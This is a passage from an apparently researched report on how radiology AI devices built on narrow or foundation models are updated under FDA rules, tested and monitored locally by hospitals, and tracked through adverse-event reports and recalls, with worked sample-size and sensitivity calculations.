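Changes after clearance are a problem for both narrow models and adapted foundation models. In the United States, if a change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the vendor documents its reasoning internally and does not need a new submission. A larger change normally requires a new 510(k). The Special 510(k), which Aidoc used for its CARE1 rib-fracture software, is a quicker version.

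The alternative is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the vendor submits with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the vendor can later make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan (Ballard Spahr, 2025, on the agency's final guidance). According to the National Law Review, a PCCP contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects on safety and effectiveness.

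A plan for software like Aidoc's dissection device might work like this. (The example is invented, not taken from Aidoc.)

1. **Listed change.** The vendor may retrain the network on more CT scans, with the same network design, the same kind of input and the same medical claim.
2. **Protocol.** The new training scans must come from hospitals that supplied none of the test scans. The new version must have a lower confidence bound above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and its sensitivity must not be more than three points below the current version's. If it passes, the vendor tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble.
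3. **Impact assessment.** Most of the new scans may come from one scanner manufacturer, which could make the device worse on the others. The vendor therefore also has to report results for each manufacturer separately.

In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, the FDA divides the modification protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and asks vendors to show which steps apply to each planned change. If the new version fails the performance evaluation, or the vendor wants to add abdominal scans to the claim, the plan does not cover the change.

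This suits a narrow model well, because retraining on more data is easy to describe in advance. A vendor that builds its own base model could also list a particular kind of update. Describing updates is much harder when the base model belongs to another company, because the device maker would be asking the FDA to approve changes that the supplier hasn't yet decided on. Hall Render sees a tension between plans that depend on predefined changes and models that develop in ways nobody can fully specify.

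A device maker might try a general formula, such as "any later version of the base model that passes these tests". The FDA would then have to rely entirely on the tests, and a reviewer could reasonably refuse to do that. The FDA's discussion paper considers options for changes to generative devices that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorization before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks how device makers can detect a supplier's updates and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

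A change made under a PCCP doesn't produce a new clearance record, which is a disadvantage for outside auditors. Aidoc's summary for the CARE1 rib-fracture version at least gave new figures for sensitivity and specificity. If a PCCP had covered the switch, the public might have had only the 2023 results. The FDA could fix this by requiring vendors to publish test results for every update.

The FDA's list of AI devices has no column for PCCPs, so counting how many recent clearances include one requires checking individual records. According to Covington, the first plans date from 2020, before Congress formally authorized them. About three quarters of the devices on the list in September 2026 were already there in mid-2025, before the latest guidance, so plans are probably still uncommon across the list.

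### One update, ten devices

Suppose a company sells ten triage devices, each for one disease and all built on the same base model. It then retrains the base model on a million more scans. The effect on the devices depends on how the company adapted the model.

If the ten devices share one frozen copy of the base model, replacing it changes all of them at once. The company then has to retrain the ten small classifiers, because they were trained on the old model's outputs, and choose new thresholds. If it fine-tuned a separate copy for each device, the old copies keep working. It can then move the devices to the new base model one at a time, although it may end up supporting several versions at once. Aidoc describes its devices' modules as fine-tuned from a locked model, so it should be able to update them one at a time.

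Each device then needs its own test, and an 80% goal isn't enough to catch a drop in performance. A device whose sensitivity fell from 97% to 92% would still pass easily with 140 positive scans, about as many as Aidoc used for each finding in its 11-finding device. A better test is to run the old and new versions on the same scans and check that the new one isn't meaningfully worse.

This takes more scans than vendors usually have. Suppose the two versions are in fact equally good, and each catches 2% of cases that the other misses. To have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has not dropped by three points or more, the company would need about 350 positive scans for each device:

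| | Ten devices on one base model | Ten unrelated narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that may change when one model is retrained | 10 | 1 |
| Positive readings needed to retest them | 3,500 | 350 |
| Chance that a harmless update looks significantly worse on at least one device | 40% | 5% |

(The last row assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test and independent results.)

The table favors narrow models, but it covers only one update. If the owner of the ten narrow models retrains each one once a year, it also has to run ten tests and find 3,500 positive readings, the same total as with a shared base model. The main difference is that the narrow models change separately, so a bad update to one affects one disease, while a bad batch of pretraining data in a shared base model could affect all ten devices in the same week.

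The shared model makes a fault easier to detect when the fault affects every device. Suppose the new base model handles scans from one manufacturer badly, so that sensitivity on those scans falls from 97% to 90% for every disease. If each device has 140 positive test scans and a quarter come from that manufacturer, the expected number of misses on those 35 scans rises from about one to three or four. Nobody would notice that in a single device. Across all ten devices, the expected number of misses on the 350 such readings rises from about 10 to 35, which is hard to overlook.

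A company can do this only if it has all ten sets of results. If ten separate companies license the same base model, each sees two or three extra misses and probably attributes them to chance. Only the supplier or the FDA could combine the results, and neither has a routine way to collect them. If the supplier committed in a master file to giving notice of updates, all ten companies would at least know to look for problems at the same time.

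Without PCCPs, the company might also have to file ten Special 510(k)s for one update to the base model. If an outside supplier sets a shutdown date for the old version, ten device makers would have to finish testing and get clearance by then or take their products off the market. Aidoc already has at least four cleared devices built on a foundation model, including a second multi-finding device, which Innolitics lists as cleared in February 2026. Aidoc controls its base model, so it can at least choose when to update.

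### The petition to skip premarket review

A petition filed in 2025 asks the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from the 510(k) process. It covers triage devices and software that detects or diagnoses disease on images. The FDA's summary appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025, and comments were due by 27 February 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

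Under the proposed partial exemption, a device would still have to meet the special controls, including the testing requirements, but the FDA wouldn't check the results before the device went on sale. The petitioners argue that the special controls for detection and diagnosis devices are "largely aligned, with all the same key elements", and that the FDA already has the authority to replace some premarket review with surveillance after sale. They cite a partial exemption from 2018 as a precedent, probably the one for genetic risk tests, which lets a company add tests to its range without further review once the FDA has cleared its first.

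The strongest argument for the petition comes from companies that sell in both Europe and the United States. According to Innolitics (2026), Harrison.ai, AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim all told the FDA that their American products are much narrower than their European ones because of regulation rather than science. If they are right, a narrow claim may reflect the cost of clearing each finding more than any limit of the model. But selling a broader product in Europe doesn't show that the product is accurate on every finding.

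The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, opposed the petition as written in comments filed on 24 February. The Radiological Society of North America also opposed it as written, according to Innolitics. Both worried that there is no adequate system for monitoring these devices after sale, and that AI can fail without anyone noticing. This objection seems hard to answer, since the petition relies on surveillance to catch the errors that reviewers would otherwise have looked for.

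The exemption would probably matter most for foundation models, which make it easy to add new findings. A company with one cleared device could adapt its base model to a second disease, then a third, and release each version without review. There might also be no public record of how well each version worked. Nearly all the figures for Aidoc's devices come from summaries that the company had to write for its 510(k)s, and an exempt device would have no such summary unless the FDA made publication a condition of the exemption.

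The petition doesn't seem to have changed anything so far. By law, the FDA has 120 days after publishing such a notice to announce its decision, so the deadline would have been in late April 2026. But after the discussion paper came out that August, lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that the FDA's regulation of AI devices had not changed. DeepHealth still went through FDA clearance for its chest X-ray software, which it announced in September.

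## How hospitals test and monitor the devices they buy

Only the hospital can find out how a device performs on local scans, since the premarket file covers its performance on the vendor's test scans. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under this professional guideline, which does not have the force of law, practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools, run acceptance tests on local data, monitor the results and set rules for when to stop using a tool.

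### Reading the vendor's documents

The first documents to read are the instructions for use, which describe the intended patients and the premarket test. Some vendors also publish a model card, a short fact sheet in a standard format. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, runs a public registry of these cards.

Aidoc's card for its rib-fracture software gives the version (RibFx-02-RT), the release date, the countries where it is sold, the intended users and the minimum patient age. It doesn't describe the training scans. For more detail, it cites a user guide and the 510(k) summary, where Aidoc mentions only a larger training set. The card also predates the CARE1 version, so a buyer wouldn't learn about the base model from it.

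A hospital needs to ask more questions about an adapted foundation model than about a narrow one. Besides asking about the labelled scans used in training, it needs to find out the name and version of the base model, which of the hospital's other products use the same base model, and whether its own scans were used in pretraining. In the practice parameter, the college encourages manufacturers to provide summaries of their training data, results for subgroups and notes on each new version. Hospitals often haven't received this information. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which 34% of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI had information about training and validation data for all their tools.

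In the version its council received for the vote, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also warns of drift, limited clinical validation and unclear liability in tools built on foundation models. But it recommends additional oversight only for AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. A cleared device built on a foundation model therefore goes through the same steps as a narrow one.

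### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the device analyses a hospital's scans but the radiologists don't see its output. The hospital later compares the output with the radiologists' reports. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, starts with offline testing on local data, followed by limited and then full deployment.

The hospital can test the device on past scans or live ones. Past scans are quicker, because staff can search several years of reports for positive cases. Live scans take longer but also show whether the right scans reach the software. For an adapted foundation model, they also ensure that the test scans weren't in the pretraining data, since a scan taken today can't have been. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* used this design, running its model on slides made after the model was finalized.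 A narrow model needs the same protection if the hospital supplied some of its training scans, but it is easier to find out whether the hospital did.

### Why local results differ

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* shows how far local results can differ from those in a device's clearance file. Researchers at Emory University evaluated Aidoc's two lung-clot devices, one for suspected clots and one for unexpected ones, on scans taken at 17 facilities between April 2023 and April 2025.

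| | At clearance | At Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected clots: sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Suspected clots: specificity | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Unexpected clots: sensitivity | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Unexpected clots: specificity | 90.1% | 99.8% |

The first device missed about 433 of 3,279 scans with clots, compared with about 170 expected at its clearance sensitivity. It falsely flagged about 240 scans, compared with about 1,630 expected at its clearance specificity. This looks like the effect of a stricter operating point, but the researchers couldn't confirm that Emory was running the version the FDA had cleared. Both devices were cleared before Aidoc announced CARE1, so they were probably narrow models, yet their sensitivity still dropped.

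A device's sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. The first device found 99.3% of the largest clots, which straddle the main branching of the lung artery, but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. It found 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of older ones. About 12% of Emory's cases were older clots. At a hospital where 30% of cases were older clots, the same device would have a sensitivity of about 82%. But the mix of patients can't explain the whole gap, because even the 89.7% for acute clots is below the clearance figure.

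Some of the gap may come from labeling errors. The researchers used a language model to label the radiologists' reports, and in a hand-checked sample it labeled about 8% of the clot-free reports positive. The error rate across the study must have been much lower, since only 433 scans had a positive label and no flag. But if the model mislabeled just 1% of the clot-free reports, and the device correctly left those scans unflagged, the device's true sensitivity would be about 95%, the same as at clearance. Checking even 50 of the 433 apparent misses by hand would help show how much of the gap is real.

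Other features of the study favor the device. The radiologists had seen its flags, which may have led them to report subtle clots they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the scans ordered for suspected clots because the report was uncertain or the image quality was poor, but a hospital has to use the device on such scans too.

Local disease rates mainly affect what share of a model's flags are correct. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* tested a model on 23,251 chest X-ray studies from an emergency department, 2.5% of which showed a rib fracture. The model found 431 of the 579 fracture cases and raised 1,357 false flags, so about three in four flags were wrong.

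### How many scans a local test needs

The main limit on a local test is the number of scans that show the disease. To estimate a sensitivity near 95% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 73 positive scans:

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 73

(A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate covers 95% of chance variation.) If 2.5% of scans are positive, the hospital needs about 2,900 scans to get 73 positives. Collecting them would take about three months at 30 eligible scans a day, or 19 months at five a day.

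This formula slightly understates the uncertainty for a sensitivity so close to 100%. If the device found 69 of the 73, the exact confidence interval would run from 86.6% to 98.5%, with the lower end about eight points below the estimate. Specificity is much easier to measure. With 300 disease-free scans, a hospital could estimate a specificity near 95% to within about 2.5 points.

A device with eleven findings needs 73 positives for each, or 803 in total. One scan can count toward all eleven, so 2,900 scans would still be enough if every finding were present in 2.5% of them. In practice, the rarest finding determines the size of the test:

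| Share of scans with the rarest finding | Scans needed for 73 positives | Time at 30 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2,920 | 3 months |
| 1% | 7,300 | 8 months |
| 0.5% | 14,600 | 16 months |
| 0.2% | 36,500 | 3.3 years |

These rates are hypothetical. To be 95% confident that all eleven estimates are within five points, the hospital needs about 153 positives for each finding, which roughly doubles the numbers in the table. It also needs the correct answer for each of the eleven findings on every scan, or about 32,000 answers for the smallest test. Reports may not provide them, because a radiologist who finds a kidney stone may not mention that the spleen is intact.

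The amount of testing depends on how many findings the maker claims the device can detect, not on how the maker trained it. Testing the CARE1 rib-fracture device requires 73 positive cases, the same number as its narrow predecessor.

A small hospital can still run a test that catches serious failures. Suppose it collects 20 positive scans, which takes about 800 scans if 2.5% are positive, and decides not to use the device clinically if it misses four or more. A device with a true sensitivity of 95% would fail less than 2% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 70% would fail 89% of the time. The test is much worse at catching moderate problems, since a device with a sensitivity of 85% would fail only 35% of the time.

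Hospitals can also pool their cases. Four hospitals with 20 positives each would have 80 between them, enough for a fairly precise estimate. But a good average could hide poor results at one of them, so pooling makes most sense among hospitals with similar scanners and patients.

### Choosing an operating point and going live

If the vendor offers several operating points, the hospital has to decide how many false flags it will accept to catch one more case. Products for the same job can differ widely. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* mentions one chest X-ray tool with 99.6% sensitivity and 67.4% specificity, and another with 47.0% sensitivity and 92.0% specificity. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the first tool would flag about 393 and miss almost none of the abnormal ones, while the second would flag about 119 and miss 53 abnormal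 ones.

A hospital that tries several settings and keeps the best one will overestimate that setting's accuracy unless it then tests it on new scans. With only 20 positive cases, it is better to choose one setting in advance, usually the vendor's default, and test only that. Aidoc's 11-finding device has five settings for each finding, which makes nearly 49 million combinations, too many for any hospital to compare even if Aidoc lets customers choose freely.

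The college's guideline allows part of the acceptance testing to take place after a small group of radiologists has started using the device. This stage is also a good opportunity to measure whether the device saves time, which a silent trial can't show. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) reports that the time saved on scans with lung clots varied with how radiologists worked. Even a triage device that makes no errors can save little time in a department that already reads urgent scans within minutes.

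When the software goes live, the hospital should record its exact version to avoid the problem Emory had. For an adapted model, the record should also include the base model's version, if the vendor discloses it.

### Monitoring with radiologists' reports

Once a device is in use, a hospital can keep comparing its flags with the radiologists' reports. The college's Assess-AI registry automates this. Participating hospitals submit the device's outputs, the reports without patients' names, and details of each scan. The registry uses a language model to extract the diagnosis from each report and calculates how often the device agrees with it. According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), hospitals can break down the results by scanner and software version, compare their results with those of other hospitals, and review individual disagreements.

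This helps small hospitals most, because the registry can pool cases that each hospital sees only rarely. But in 2026 it supported only 12 uses, including brain bleeds, lung clots and collapsed lungs. Rib fractures, aortic dissection and all eleven findings of Aidoc's abdominal device were missing. For now, the registry is more useful for common single-finding products than for the broad ones that are hardest to test locally.

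Agreement with reports is only a rough measure of accuracy. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) monitored a commercial brain-bleed detector from Viz.ai by using nine language models to read the reports of 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,726 reports by hand, mostly from cases where the detector and the language models disagreed, and judged 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to use. The language models also often mistook bruising on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull.

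The detector's score depended on which language models read the reports. It scored 0.522 when GPT-4o alone read them and 0.571 when all nine models voted, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that changed the language models reading its reports could therefore see an apparent improvement in a detector that hadn't changed. This problem arises with any type of imaging model because it comes from the reports.

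Reviewing disagreements by hand avoids much of this and can take little work. At Emory, the first device and the reports disagreed on about 670 of 30,678 scans, or 2.2%. At that rate, a hospital with ten such scans a day would have one or two disagreements a week to review. The review can't reveal cases that both the device and the radiologist missed, and such cases become more likely if radiologists start to rely on the device. Occasionally rereading a few random unflagged scans would help, though finding missed cases of a rare disease would require rereading a great many.

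### Detecting drift without labels

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy, often because the scans or patients have changed. A hospital can look for signs of it without knowing which patients have the disease. It can track the inputs, such as scanner models, software versions and slice thickness, or how often the device raises a flag.

Suppose a device analyses 1,000 scans a month, of which 25 show the disease. It flags 24 of these and 26 scans without the disease, for a total of 50. The monthly total will vary by chance, so a common rule is to investigate only if it moves more than three standard deviations from its average, which in this case means below 29 or above 71. If a new scanner doubled the number of false flags, the total would rise to about 76 and trigger an investigation.

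If sensitivity falls from 95% to 75%, the device flags 19 of the 25 diseased scans instead of 24, and the total number of flagged scans falls from 50 to 45, well within the normal range. The hospital would need about 14,500 scans, more than a year's worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small change in the flag rate. Someone who checked the 25 diseased scans each month would see the number of misses rise from about one to six.

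Flag rates reveal a burst of false alarms better than a loss of sensitivity, which is usually more dangerous. They can also change when the device is working properly, for example if the hospital opens a trauma center and sees more fractures. Monitoring the inputs can show that the scans have changed, but not whether the device now makes more mistakes.

A device that flags many findings can help a hospital tell whether a change in flag rates comes from the patients or the images. A new trauma center should raise the flag rates for fractures and injured organs but not for appendicitis. If all eleven rates change in the same week, as they might after a scanner upgrade, the images are a more likely cause than the patients. A hospital with several single-finding devices built on one base model could make the same comparison. The vendor can also track the model's scores and features, while a hospital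 with a triage device usually has only the flags.

When the software changes, the hospital can rerun its acceptance test on the same stored scans. If the vendor has replaced a base model shared by several devices, the hospital should retest every affected device.

### Taking a device offline

The college recommends deciding in advance who can take a device offline. It also suggests specific stop rules, though its examples mostly concern children, such as repeatedly sending their scans to the wrong software. A stop rule for a triage device might be to pause it if it misses four of the last 20 confirmed cases. (If the hospital applies this continuously rather than once, a good device will eventually trip it by chance, so a pause should lead to a review rather than automatic removal.)

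Pausing a triage device is fairly safe because every scan returns to the ordinary reading queue. Going back to an earlier version may be harder. Emory's devices run in a private cloud, and a hospital with a similar setup may depend on the vendor to restore the old software. Before signing the contract, such a hospital should negotiate notice of updates and a way to reverse them.

When a device fails, the type of model affects how much the hospital has to pause or check. The hospital can switch off a narrow device without affecting others, but if the fault might lie in a base model, it should also check its other products built on that model. With a broad device, it may have to stop using ten findings that work in order to turn off one that doesn't. Staff should also consider whether the hospital has to report the failure to the manufacturer or the FDA.

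### How many hospitals do this

Most of these checks are voluntary. ARCH-AI, the American College of Radiology's recognition program for hospitals and imaging centers, requires a governance group, an inventory, a documented process for testing on local data and a way to monitor performance. Hospitals attest that they meet the criteria, which set no minimum number of test scans, according to the college's *Site Attestation Information*. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities were in ARCH-AI, but only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI. Those numbers have probably grown since. The college expects its council to approve a formal accreditation program in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

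The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. They advise hospitals to ask vendors for model cards and bias data, test tools on local data and audit them regularly for bias, as *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarizes. In June 2026 the commission launched a voluntary certification that covers a hospital's procedures but doesn't validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

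The Pew survey is the most relevant evidence on compliance because it covers imaging, but it is from 2022. Among hospitals using cleared imaging AI, 26% had tested every tool on their own patients' images, and 21% had tested none. Once the tools were in use, 31% monitored them at set intervals, 34% did so occasionally or when problems arose, and 23% did not monitor them.

Newer surveys give higher figures but cover predictive AI in health records, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals using such tools in 2024 checked at least some of them for accuracy and 79% monitored some after launch, but only 58% monitored all or most of them. According to Healthcare Dive, a separate study in *Health Affairs* found that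 61% had tested on local data for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system were more likely to do both.

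## Failures and recalls reported after devices reach the market

Hospitals usually don't share what they learn from monitoring a device, so outsiders hear of a failure mainly when someone reports it to the FDA or the vendor recalls the product. Few people file such reports about image-reading software, and most reports on AI devices have little to do with how the vendor trained the model.

### How a failure reaches the record

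US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can choose to report any event through the FDA's MedWatch website.

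The reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Each entry names the device and its manufacturer, gives the dates, and classifies the event as one of these three types. It also includes a short description of the event and any comments from the manufacturer, as *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains.

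In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. For software, the correction can be an update. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). The FDA puts a recall in class I if the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, class II if the harm would probably be temporary or the chance of serious harm is slight, and class III if harm is unlikely.

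A malfunction is a device's failure to perform as intended, which is easy to recognize when a scanner's arm moves by itself but hard to identify from a single AI error. A device sold with a sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss one diseased scan in 20, so a single miss is consistent with the label. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can say whether the model malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but MAUDE takes reports of single events and has no way to record that kind of evidence.

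### How a missed finding goes unreported

Suppose a patient with chest pain has a CT scan at night, and the triage device fails to flag a small aortic dissection. The scan stays in the ordinary queue. If a radiologist opens it 40 minutes later and sees the tear, the patient goes to surgery and the miss leaves almost no trace. An alert might have saved half an hour, but nobody knows when the radiologist would have opened the scan after an alert, and the device's label doesn't rule out such a miss.

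If the radiologist misses the tear too, the record is even less helpful. The written report describes a normal aorta, so a hospital that checks the device against reports will count the scan as a correct negative. When the patient comes back sicker two days later, a review will probably ask why the radiologist missed the tear. The reviewer has little reason to check whether the software raised an alert, because the software was never supposed to make the diagnosis. The case will look like a reading error on paper, even if the device contributed to the harm because the radiologist hurried when there was no alert.

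A device can miss many findings without causing a reportable event. The lung-clot device at Emory had about 433 apparent misses. Apart from labeling errors, these were all clots that a radiologist had found, so few are likely to have caused a reportable injury.

People also fail to report events they should. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, lists the usual reasons: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports events.

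### What the reports contain

Three counts of MAUDE reports on AI devices give quite different totals, because they use different device lists and periods:

| | Devices searched | Reports found | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943, from 2010 to 2023 | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 489, on 36 devices | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
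| Reuters | 1,357 | at least 1,401, from 2021 to October 2025 | 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

(The second row comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, and the third from Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026.)

A few products account for most of the reports. In the data from Babic and colleagues, 63% of reports concern a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter, neither of which reads medical images. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This contradicts their own table, where the reports fall under 20 product codes and the four largest codes cover only 82%.

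The reports often lack important details. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and about a third have no date. According to the paper, 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. (The paper's counts give 65% rather than 73%.) The event type can also be misleading. Both people whose deaths were reported had used the glucose meter, but in neither case did the family member who reported the death blame the device.

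Few reports concern the AI itself. Only 8% of those that Reuters found mention software, algorithms or programming. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an older analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that 16% described actual harm. But only 25 of the 266 were mainly about an algorithm's errors, while 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly for mechanical and electrical faults. Eighteen reports resulted from mistakes in using a device, and 10 of those involved harm, a far higher share than among reports of device faults.

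Roughly nine in ten reports on AI devices would probably read much the same if the device had no AI in it. Anyone who compared narrow and adapted models by counting all of these reports would therefore mostly be comparing machinery.

### Recalls

Two studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices.

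Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls for the 60 devices, many of which had more than one. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls. The most noticed result was that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. That is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison is also somewhat biased against AI devices, because many were new when the team collected its data in November 2024, and a device cleared that spring could only have had an early recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers, but they come from a public FDA database, so anyone can repeat the count.

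Both teams looked for a link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. In Lee's study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. In Ren's data, companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no information either way. After Ren's team adjusted for other differences, missing information raised the recall rate by a factor of only 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. The team counted a factor as relevant if it had an 80% probability of raising the risk, which is a low bar. The link is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the summary of Ren's paper suggests.

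Whether a device included hardware mattered much more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, which includes triage devices.

MAUDE also gave little warning of recalls. Ren and colleagues searched it together with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, where manufacturers must issue a notice when they correct a device already in use. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either source. Another 25 devices on the FDA's list had a European notice but no MAUDE report, so an auditor of an American product should check the European notices too. Devices with a European notice were more likely to have an American recall, though this is partly circular, since correcting one fault worldwide may produce both.

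It is also hard to identify the faulty part from recall records. Chen and colleagues found that device design and software design account for half of the recalls of AI devices, but "software design" could cover both a shortcut learned in training and a bug in the image viewer. The recorded cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's own investigation. Some fixes may never appear as recalls. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a software-version update, and Lee's count leaves out any update that the company didn't label a recall.

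### Faults in the model and faults around it

In June 2025 someone reported to the FDA that Sonio Detect, software that helps analyze prenatal ultrasound images, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". (This date comes from the text of a Reuters article, but a caption in the same article says June 2022.) The report attributes the alleged errors to the algorithm and doesn't mention any harm to a patient. Sonio Detect's owner, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. That reply doesn't address whether the labels were wrong. To determine that, an auditor would need the images, the software version and the number of scans labeled correctly, none of which are in Reuters' account of the report.

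A 2019 report concerns HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. A patient had a negative result and later developed serious chest pain. A further CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and the patient needed urgent catheterization. HeartFlow reported an injury, investigated, and concluded that an analyst had made the mistake rather than the software. Babic and colleagues therefore treat the report as misclassified. That seems too generous to the product, because the doctors received a wrong answer whichever step produced it, although a count of algorithm errors would have to exclude this case.

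Some faults lie in how software handles or displays an image. In 2020 Synaptive Medical recalled its ClearCanvas software because a defect degraded the quality of mammograms and could lead to misdiagnosis. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ClearCanvas RIS/PACS* (2020) shows that the recall stayed open for more than four years. In August 2025 Change Healthcare began a recall of its radiology software, which FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025) also lists as Class 2. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0030-2026* (2025) reports that the software might not display a radiology report in full. A hospital could mistake either fault for an error by a diagnostic model, if poor images caused an AI device to miss a tumor or the last lines of a correct report didn't appear on the screen. Data transfer can also fail, and one of the 266 older reports concerned trouble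 importing CT scans into a radiotherapy planning system.

Doctors can also use a working device for the wrong purpose. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that some providers might not understand the purpose of software that flags blocked brain arteries. The software can't rule out a blockage, and some versions don't check every artery. A doctor who assumes that no alert means no blockage could miss a stroke. The FDA based its warning on "information from real-world use", but it doesn't seem to have learned of the problem from MAUDE. The analysis of 266 reports covered the years just before the letter and included known products of this type, yet it found no reports about them.

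Faulty image viewers, failed data transfers and hurried doctors can affect narrow models and adapted foundation models equally. Only faults in the model itself, like the one alleged in Sonio Detect, can help to compare the two kinds of training, and these are the hardest to confirm from a short written description.

### Reports on devices with foundation models

None of these studies sorts reports or recalls by whether the device uses a foundation model. The closest evidence comes from *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the British regulatory consultancy Hardian Health. It reports no adverse events or recalls for the 83 devices in the radiology triage software category. An FDA clearance letter from January 2026 shows that Aidoc's triage devices belong to this category. If the finding is correct, nobody had reported a problem with any of Aidoc's foundation-model devices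 by the time of the search, probably in 2026.

The count of zero is doubtful, however, because Babic's table has two reports in the same category, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. Hardian's list of products with reports also leaves out Sonio Detect. Babic's data end in 2023, a year before the first CARE1 clearance, so those two reports almost certainly concern narrow devices. If so, the published total is two reports for narrow triage software and none for adapted foundation models, far too few to compare the two.

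The adapted devices have also had little time to fail. Half of the recalls in Ren's study came more than 458 days after authorization. Lee and colleagues give the share of AI devices recalled within one year (3.4%) and within three years (6.5%), so it is possible to estimate how many recalls to expect by early December 2026 for Aidoc's four known foundation-model devices:

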